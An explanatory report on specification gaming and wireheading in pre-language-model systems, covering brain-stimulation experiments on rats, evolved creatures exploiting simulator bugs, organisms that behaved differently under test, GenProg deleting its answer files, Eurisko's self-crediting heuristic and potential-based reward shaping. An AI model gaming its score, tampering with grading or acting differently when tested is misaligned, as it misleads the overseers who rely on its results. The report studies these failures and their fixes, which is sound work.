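# Specification-gaming anecdotes and wireheading theory in reinforcement learning before language models

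## What do specification gaming and wireheading mean?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Wireheading is an agent taking control of its reward signal instead of earning reward by doing its task. In this report, both terms refer to machines that pursue a numerical score and get a high one without doing the job. Before 2022, two different groups wrote about these behaviours. Engineers who trained robots, game-playing programs and simulated creatures repeatedly came across specification gaming by accident and shared the stories. Theorists studied wireheading, mostly on paper, by asking what an ideally capable agent would do if it could control its own reward signal. We need some vocabulary to ask precisely whether either group learned from the other.

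### How a score steers a machine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Whatever the agent acts on is the environment. For example, a cleaning robot might photograph the floor once a minute. A small piece of software, the reward function, checks each photograph and gives one point if the floor looks clean and nothing if it doesn't. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as vacuuming when there are crumbs ahead or docking when the battery is low. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

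Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$ (where the robot stands, where the dirt lies), a set of actions $A$, a table of probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the present state already contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

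$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Clean floors appear nowhere in that sum. The designer's wishes get in only through $R$, so it helps to keep two numbers apart: the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the intended reward, which it would receive if reward tracked what the designer wanted.

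Many of the older stories come from evolutionary algorithms. The designer might generate a hundred random control programs for the robot, run each one for a shift, and score it with a fitness function that counts the clean-looking photographs. The algorithm keeps the best programs, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. A program need not receive any reward or learn anything during its run, because selection uses the total score afterwards. As in reinforcement learning, the score can differ from what the designer wants.

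### Three ways to score without cleaning

Suppose a shift lasts 60 minutes, so that the robot takes 60 photographs. Cleaning the room properly takes half an hour, during which the photographs still show dirt. Leaving discounting aside, and with invented but plausible times for the alternatives, the totals come out like this:

| What the robot does | Minutes before the first paid photograph | Points in the shift |
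|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 30 | 30 |
| Parks in front of a corner that was clean already | 1 | 59 |
| Rewrites the reward software to pay 100 points a photograph | 10 | 5,000 |
| Tapes a picture of a clean floor over its lens | 5 | 55 |

An algorithm that compares only the totals will put cleaning last.

Parking in front of the clean corner is specification gaming. The camera works, the photographs are genuine, and the software does what the designer wrote. The fault is in the designer's rule, which rewards clean photographs without requiring them to cover the room. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a real case in *Specification gaming*. The designers of a stacking task wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking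 it.

Reward tampering means any inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. One type is reward function tampering, where the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, or the number that comes out of it. Rewriting the software is an example. Another type is input tampering, where the rule is unchanged and computes correctly but receives false input, as when the agent tapes a picture over the lens. The delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, is the extreme case of input tampering.

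These cases are worth separating mainly because they need different fixes. The designer can fix the parked robot with a better rule, such as one that requires photographs of every square metre, but no rule will fix a robot that can replace the rule. The textbook formalism also hides the problem. It treats $R$ as fixed and lets the agent see the state directly, so it has no obvious way to represent a rewritten rule or a covered lens. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. That assumption holds in a sealed-off simulator but fails for a machine in the world, where the reward function is stored on a physical computer and the preferences behind it are in somebody's head.

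### A disputed line

The distinction is less clear if the robot instead drags a rug over a stain. This looks like gaming because the camera and software are untouched, but it could equally be called input tampering because the rug hides the dirt from the lens much as the tape did. The answer depends on where the sensor ends and the room begins, which designers seldom specify. A similar case occurred in a grasping task where the reward came from human judgements. The agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the person watching into thinking it had a grip. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this under mistakes in a learned reward rather than under tampering, although the person judging saw a misleading image.

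They also place reward tampering inside specification gaming, as one of three problems a designer has to solve, along with capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding false assumptions about the setting. They concede that the boundary can disappear. A system that directs traffic may satisfy its users and earn high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The nudging changes the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

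Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, defines wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of performing the actions that the reward goes with. He applies the term broadly, to counterfeit money, endless loops in which a machine repeats some simple rewarded action, and sensory illusions, which he calls indirect wireheading. He also uses a student who copies another student's work as an example of wireheading, while Krakovna and colleagues use the same example to illustrate specification gaming. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, draws finer distinctions than either, with one chapter on agents that delude themselves and another on agents that corrupt the generator of their rewards, and a different remedy for each.

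The terms a writer used are therefore a poor guide to which problem they had in mind. The narrow usage, which separates tampering from a badly chosen rule, is better for historical comparison. On Yampolskiy's usage, any machine stuck in a loop that earns reward counts as a wireheader, so the two subjects would overlap by definition.

### Rats, fiction and the word "wireheading"

The idea of wireheading goes back to an experiment on rats in the early 1950s. James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, was stimulating rats' brains to study a region involved in controlling sleep, but one rat's electrode landed in a different nerve pathway. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account of what followed. The rat got a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of its box, and it kept going back. Olds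 took this for curiosity at first. The next day he found that he could steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then starved it for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food.

Olds then ran the formal experiment with Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The Stanford neuroscience blog NeuWrite West describes the design in *Olds & Milner, 1954*. For three hours the lever delivered a brief pulse to the rat's brain, and for another 30 minutes it did nothing. The experimenters recorded the share of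 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If the rat pressed more when the lever was live, they took the electrode site to be rewarding; if it pressed less, they took the site to be punishing. They found many rewarding sites, some that the rats strongly avoided, and others that made no difference. Stimulating the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, gave control over the animal that they called extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

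Olds later reported, in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), that without rewarding current a rat pressed the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With rewarding current, rats pressed it 200 or more times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the best electrode sites. They crossed an electrified grid to get from one lever to another, and tolerated more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food would for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably over a full day, as if they had had enough.

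Olds thought the current excited cells that normally pass on the effects of food and sex. If so, the rat received the signal without the food or sex, which is why the experiment became the standard analogy for a machine that feeds itself reward. One difference is that the rat pressed a lever that someone else had wired to its brain, while the machine in the theory does the wiring itself.

The word "wirehead" comes from fiction. People often credit it to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", about a death from electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. However, in a message-board thread titled *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who looked through the story reported finding only the phrase "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973. This evidence is weak, but it leaves the date of the word's origin uncertain. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers'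 slang, derives the word "probably" from science-fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict, but gives it an unrelated meaning, an expert in communications hardware.

The word passed from fiction to futurists, people who write about what technology may do to human life. *Wirehead Hedonism*, on the philosopher David Pearce's site HedWeb, retells the experiments and applies the fictional term to the laboratory animal, calling it a "rodent wirehead". In the mailing-list post *Re: Mind Control, 1965*, apparently from October 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers a question about brain stimulation by naming Olds, Niven's story, Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* and Pearce's writing. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, so at least one person in that debate already knew of the experiments, the fiction and the futurist writing.

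### What would show that one line of work informed the other

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they differ a lot in strength: a citation, a borrowed example, a shared author, and an experiment or definition that would not have existed otherwise.

Citations are the easiest evidence to count but prove the least, because authors may cite a paper to be polite, sketch a history or satisfy a reviewer. Yampolskiy cites Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for the origin of the word "wireheading", but he cites the futurist Pearce for the detail that rats cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. He adds that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sleep and food and led to an early death, which is hard to reconcile with the rat that pressed for 26 hours, slept, and woke up to press again. His proposals for protecting a machine's reward function would be the same if he had never mentioned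 rats.

A missing citation is also weak evidence that one writer did not influence another. Hibbard thanks Laurent Orseau, one of the two inventors of the delusion box, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, for corrections and suggestions. The thanks suggest that both men had read his work, whereas a reference list could show only that he had read theirs. The acknowledgement doesn't specify what either man suggested, and they may only have pointed out typing errors. But ideas do spread through such exchanges, and through talks, videos and posts like Yudkowsky's, which nobody has to cite.

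Borrowed examples are better evidence of influence when they are unusual. Anyone who has been to school could think of the copying student, but a theorist who discusses a racing boat that circles for points in one particular video game got that example from somewhere. Even then, the theorist may have added it to an argument that was already complete. Two authors may also resemble each other because both drew on a third source, such as the story of King Midas, with which Krakovna and colleagues open.

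Their article's nine authors included Victoria Krakovna, who had compiled a public list of specification-gaming examples, and Tom Everitt, who had worked on the theory of agents that corrupt their own reward. Shared authorship therefore connected the two subjects by 2020. It is unclear whether ideas passed between them in earlier years, or whether the same people simply pursued the two interests in separate papers.

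The fourth kind of evidence is the strongest but the hardest to get, because nobody can rerun history without one of the literatures. One can still check the dates, read what the authors say prompted their work, and look for details that make sense only in light of the other literature. For example, if an engineer builds a test world with a switch that blinds the agent's own camera, the switch very likely came from the theory, because no ordinary cleaning task calls for one.

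## What did programs do before 2016 that their makers had not intended?

Most recorded accidents from before 2016 come from evolutionary algorithms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of them from the researchers who ran the experiments. Usually the program exploited a carelessly designed score or a faulty simulator, which is specification gaming. Two accidents came much closer to tampering: a program deleted the files that held the right answers, and a rule added its own name to the record of discoveries it hadn't made.

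### Creatures that fell, twitched and flew

Karl Sims evolved creatures built from jointed blocks. His algorithm varied both the body and the small network that drove the joints, and tested each creature in a simulated world. He typically kept 300 creatures, let the best fifth survive each round, and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows successful creatures swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube.

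To produce walking creatures, Sims scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, stiff bodies that toppled over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. Falling scored well because height is stored energy, and each creature started the test with its full height. A rigid tower of height $H$ that falls flat moves its centre sideways by about $H/2$ without using a single joint, so taller bodies scored higher speeds. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the body's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then measuring speed.

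His swimmers exploited the arithmetic of the simulator. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and Sims's first version used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting error grows with the speed of the motion. In the textbook case of a weight bouncing on a spring, each step of length $h$ multiplies the weight's energy by

$$1 + h^2\omega^2$$

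where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of bounces per second. The correct factor is 1, because a frictionless spring neither gains nor loses energy. At 60 steps a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 1% per step, while one that bounces ten times a second more than doubles its energy every step. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but some of them drew free energy from the same kind of error. They twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water at impossible speeds.

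The jumpers exploited a third flaw, in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the code threw the creature into the air. Sims patched both bugs. The system he published replaced Euler's method with a more accurate one that estimates its error and shortens the time step when the error is too large.

In work published in 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that saved computing time by taking long time steps for creatures with few cells and short ones for creatures with many. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator registered any contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out again, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate across the ground. The team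 raised the minimum body size, added damping and changed how the simulator chose its steps. In this case of specification gaming, the creature's own body determined how accurately the simulator computed its movements.

### A jump that was really a fall

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work to evolve creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and also some tall towers that scored well by standing still.

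Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some of the new winners, however, were extremely tall and improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block Krcah was measuring, high into the air.

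Lehman and colleagues give no final fix for this case, but Sims had already published a measure that might have worked. He scored jumpers by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator checks which part is lowest at every moment, a creature whose head is falling toward the floor scores almost nothing.

### Aircraft brakes and organisms under test

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. The software varied the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and the score rewarded a smooth stop that put little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

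Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved programs were applying forces too large for the computer to store as numbers. A number that exceeds its storage can roll over to zero, like a car's odometer after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded a force of zero and calculated no stress, although a real aircraft would have broken up. Feldt went on to develop the idea that evolution could help find faults in software and gaps in requirements, which later became a small research field.

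Charles Ofria got an unintended result from a system that had no fitness function in the usual sense. His organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for space. Performing certain computing tasks made their code run faster, so they copied themselves sooner. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria needed copying speeds to stay constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment, and measured how fast it copied itself there. The system destroyed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

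Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that he had been feeding the same inputs to every organism in the test environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they looked dead in the test and resumed copying at full speed outside it. The system killed fast mutants that behaved the same way everywhere and spared any that happened to respond differently to those inputs, so this behavior could evolve without any organism understanding what a test was.

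Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its lineage still gained from faster copying afterwards. Ofria finally gave up on a separate test and instead tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment, eliminating any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

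### A paused game of Tetris

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy VII presented an automatic game player at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference. It consists of two programs. The first infers what counts as winning a Nintendo game from a person's play. It searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for combinations of values that tend to go up during play, such as a score or a position in the level. The second program searches for button presses that raise those values. It tries many possible continuations, some up to 800 frames long, commits to the best-looking ten frames, and starts again.

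In Tetris, the player packs falling blocks into complete rows. Landing any block also earns a few points, so one program dropped blocks as fast as it could and never completed a row. When the stack reached the top of the screen, the program paused the game just before the next block would have ended it, and never resumed.

The program could pause because the Start button doubles as pause, and Murphy had pressed Start in his own recording to get through the menus. Every continuation in which play went on led to a loss, while pausing preserved the current score. The program had also paused in Bubble Bobble, where Murphy suggested that pausing probably even looked like modest progress, since counters such as the one for the music kept rising. The pause was useful in that game, as the program waited about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence, then unpaused and killed three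 monsters. Murphy suggested letting the search skip a turn rather than simply banning the button.

### The deleted answer files

GenProg repairs a faulty program by generating altered versions and running them against a set of tests that the user supplies. The more tests a version passes, the more new versions GenProg derives from it. Tests written for human programmers often don't check for answers that no human programmer would submit. When MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

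Both of those are specification gaming, because the tests ran on genuine output and gave the results they were written to give. In another set of experiments, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the ideal output, which was stored in text files on the same computer, and rewarded a small difference. Nothing unusual happened for several generations, and then many candidates with perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the code and found that these programs were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. With the files gone, the fitness function gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its peers.

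Lehman and colleagues say only that the result followed from how someone had written the test function. This could happen if, for instance, a script that counts differing lines reports none when it can't open one of the two files. They don't give a separate fix for this case either, but they report that in all the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

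This case meets the definition of reward tampering, since the candidate altered the process that produced its score, but it doesn't fit neatly into either type. The rule that compared the files stayed the same, which suggests input tampering. However, the target files defined a correct answer, so they were part of the specification rather than falsified observations of the world.

The deletion also differs from what theorists mean by wireheading, in which an agent gains by seizing its reward. The candidate's peers received the same perfect score, so it gained no advantage over them, and evolution cannot select among programs that all score the same. A random change produced a destructive program, and the researchers had left the files where such a program could reach them. The case shows that tampering can happen without a plan or any understanding of where scores come from, but not that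 an optimiser would seek it out.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide further discovery. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes each concept as a record with labelled slots. Heuristics were records too, so they could examine and rewrite one another. A slot called Worth rated how useful an item had been from 0 to 1,000, and Eurisko took this rating into account when choosing between rules. Other slots recorded an item's origins, including its creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the creator slot held Lenat's name in every concept's record at first, but heuristics' names filled more and more of these slots as the program ran.

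Eurisko became known for winning a tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. Each entrant had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's first fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also exploited details the game's designers had overlooked. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The organisers changed the rules after the first win.

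Lenat calls these finds loopholes rather than insights into naval design, and says this was no drawback because the aim was to win the tournament. By the definition used here, Eurisko was not gaming Lenat's specification, because it did what he wanted. Only the game's designers got something they hadn't intended. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%.

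The Eurisko accident closest to wireheading involved H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why, so they monitored the rule. They found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". Eurisko credited heuristics for their discoveries, so H59's Worth went up each time.

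H59's false entries raised its own standing above that of its rivals, and Eurisko's ordinary bookkeeping rewarded it for making more of them. This is the difference from the file-deleting candidate that matters most for the theory. In the narrow vocabulary, H59's behavior is input tampering, because the credit system worked as Lenat had designed it, but on a false record. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that H59, a rule whose action happened to be rewarded, represented its own Worth as a goal.

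Lenat had trouble stopping Eurisko's rules from tampering with their scores. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added there. He eventually set up a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This put the scoring code out of reach of the rules it scored, but left the definition of a discoverer unchanged, so it was a remedy for tampering rather than for a badly chosen scoring rule.

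The same paper describes a second bug. During what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, a heuristic arose that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. This heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko chose to eliminate, and the problem went away.

Lenat evidently found both the problem and the remedy through his own debugging. His paper's 14 references cover subjects such as knowledge representation, microchips and the tournament, and none is about brain stimulation or agents that seize their reward.

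### What people wrote down at the time

Lenat's case is the best documented of these, because he built the system and described it in a journal while the project was still running. He does not, however, give the text of H59 or explain how Eurisko arrived at it. Later versions differ from his account. An article on LessWrong, a forum popular with writers on AI risk, compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and says that one inserted its name as the creator of other useful heuristics. In Lenat's account, the rule gave itself part of the credit for discovering conjectures. The difference is small, but the later version places the fault in a different part of the program.

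Murphy also reported his results straight away. The record for Sims is mixed. He wrote in 1994 that walkers could gain speed by falling over, and explained how he prevented it. He also warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors, and described this as a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. But the somersaults, the twitching swimmers and the colliding corners come from the 2018 collection, which he co-authored 24 years after the event. His website also directs visitors to a clip of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat, so some of the evidence may survive on film.

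Krcah, Feldt, Ofria and the GenProg researchers are also co-authors of the collection, so their stories are first-hand, but they were told long after the events, from about eight years for the deleted files to 21 for the aircraft brakes. The collection cites earlier papers on all four lines of work, the oldest from 1998. However, a paper can report an experiment without mentioning what went wrong, and Lehman and colleagues say that most such surprises had never appeared in print. The outlines are probably reliable, since each teller had to find and repair the fault. Small details, especially how surprised everyone was, deserve less trust.

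### Why the stories stayed oral

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why the accidents stayed out of the literature. The first is that scientists usually report the final successful experiment as though it were the only one, and reviewers often punish those who don't. Sims's paper, for example, describes its better method for advancing time in a few sentences, without mentioning that creatures had been exploiting the previous one. The second is that surprise is subjective, and many people consider subjectivity out of place in a scientific paper. The third is that the accidents had nothing to do with the research question or got in its way. So researchers fixed the bug, carried on, and told the story at conferences and over lunch.

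Researchers did publish such faults when the fault was itself the finding. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer layers of rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological measure as the score. Evolution produced chaotic piles of rock that scored very well but that no expert would accept, and in 1999 the team published a paper presenting evolutionary algorithms as a way to debug fitness functions. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001), about re-creating Sims's work on ordinary PCs, was written partly to warn readers about the deficiencies of off-the-shelf physics engines. These papers reached people who build simulators, but someone outside the field who wondered what machines do with a badly chosen reward would have had little reason to read them.

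Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) find that such accounts still mostly circulate informally. Their paper, *AI Finds A Way*, is a sequel to the 2018 collection and covers machine learning more widely. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 had no earlier documentation.

### What an anecdote can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The file deletion proved that a program can interfere with its own grading without having any model of it. If the mechanism behind an anecdote is known, researchers can also work out where else the problem might occur. Feldt's overflow, for example, can recur in any simulator that lets numbers roll over.

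The anecdotes can't establish how often programs behave in unintended ways, because nobody counted the runs in which they didn't. With Sims's settings, one run of 50 to 100 generations creates roughly 12,000 to 24,000 creatures, and he did many runs. The story would be the same whether finding the collision bug was a rare event, limited to a few creatures in a single run, or close to a certainty, happening in every run. Counting the creatures that exploited the bug in the final population wouldn't show how often it was discovered, since one creature can fill a population with its descendants.

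The way the stories were selected for publication adds further distortions. Lehman and colleagues appealed for material on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which favours clever and funny stories. They believe that a gap between the intended score and the actual one is the most common way evolution surprises researchers. They may well be right, but they give no count. They suggest that a survey of practitioners could measure how often surprises occur.

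Another bias works in the opposite direction. Krcah checked his jumpers because they had improved tenfold, and Feldt checked his simulator because the solutions were too good and came too soon. An exploit that improved a result by 5% would have aroused no suspicion, and a published paper may still report one as a success.

Murphy's paper comes closest to showing how often programs did unintended things, because he says it documents every game he tried, including those in which nothing of the kind happened. There were seven games, all run with the same settings. In Tetris and Bubble Bobble, the program used the pause button to put off defeat. In Super Mario Bros., it exploited a bug that counts any downward movement as stomping on an enemy, even when the enemy is overhead. Seven games and one program are far too few to estimate a general rate.

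## Did reinforcement learning already have a theory of looping agents?

Reinforcement learning had a theory of looping agents by 1999, but it came from research on making agents learn faster and had nothing to do with wireheading. In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, so an agent that starts by acting at random may never find it. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate steps. Sometimes an agent collects this extra reward repeatedly and never finishes the task. A simulated cyclist and a robot footballer both did this in the 1990s, and researchers soon proved a theorem that explained why.

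### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to balance. The agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

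Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent a goal to ride to. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their comment: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

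The agent could collect reward by circling because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away. If the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to it and then 40 metres back, so the agent was rewarded for about 40 metres of progress on every lap.

In Klassen's smaller version, an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point, and without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough will earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by subtracting an extra 3 points for each step back. A step forward and a step back then lose 2 points in total, as they did before the bonus.

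The story has changed a little in the retelling. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal would risk a fall. This is a different mistake, but it would lead to much the same circling.

### The footballer that stayed by the ball

The football story is usually about a player trained by David Andre and Astro Teller. It received a reward for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as possible. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), their paper on robot football, doesn't mention this. The story may have spread by word of mouth, as the evolutionary anecdotes did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, presents it as a hypothetical example of what a football agent "might" learn.

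The scoring system that Andre and Teller did publish would have made such a player unsuccessful. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a team for a 1998 competition between simulated teams, and scored its players for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the other half, scoring goals and winning. Each of these counted for more than all the less important ones together. Kicking could change a player's score by about 0.01 at most, while a goal was worth one point. Staying near the ball could help a team that had not yet learned to score, but it could never make up for a missed goal. Andre and Teller don't say whether an earlier failure led them to this design.

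### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that needs no such ranking. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Apart from the discount, the agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back. The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

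The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent starts in state $s_0$ and passes through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

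$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is less than 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero over time. The bonuses therefore total $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't control where it starts, the bonuses shift the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal.

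Tasks that end need a little more care because the agent may be able to choose where it stops. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual solution, which is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the task. If a time limit cuts the task short, a small remainder is left. In the navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the limit is 324 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

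Ng and his co-authors also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, but in a limited sense. *Robusta* (2021) explains that if a bonus can't be written as a difference of potentials, there is at least one choice of transition probabilities and reward function for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Other slides from Brown University explain that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero. Suppose that one loop gives a net bonus of 2. If the task itself gives a penalty of 1 for going round the loop, the agent gains a point per lap and may never leave, whereas with a penalty of 5 the same bonus creates no incentive to loop. A designer who knows the task well can therefore use other bonuses safely, but only potential-based ones are safe whatever the task.

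### A boat with three targets

In a simple example, a boat race has a start, three targets (A, B and C) and a finish, each one step from the next. From C, the boat can either cross the finish line, which earns 100 points and ends the race, or turn back to A. Each target reappears before the boat returns to it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

If only the finish pays, a boat that goes straight there earns $0.9^3 \times 100 = 72.9$, and a boat that circles earns nothing. Now suppose the designer adds 20 points for each target hit, to encourage the boat along the course. Going straight to the finish earns

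$$20 + 18 + 16.2 + 72.9 = 127.1$$

while circling forever earns 20 points at every step, which comes to $20/(1 - 0.9) = 200$. The optimal policy is now to circle.

To repair this, the designer replaces the target reward with potentials of 0 at the start, 20 at A, 40 at B, 60 at C and 0 at the finish. The bonuses are then:

| Move | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.9 × 20 − 0 | +18 |
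| A to B | 0.9 × 40 − 20 | +16 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 60 − 40 | +14 |
| C back to A | 0.9 × 20 − 60 | −42 |
| C to finish | 0.9 × 0 − 60 | −60 |

The boat that finishes now earns

$$18 + 0.9 \times 16 + 0.81 \times 14 + 0.729 \times (100 - 60) = 72.9$$

which is what it earned with no bonus at all. The circling boat has 43.7 points when it first reaches C, but only 13.1 after it turns back to A. Its total keeps rising and falling as it circles, by less each time, and tends to zero. The bonus works like an advance on the prize: the boat receives it early, when it most needs guidance, and pays it back when it either finishes or turns round.

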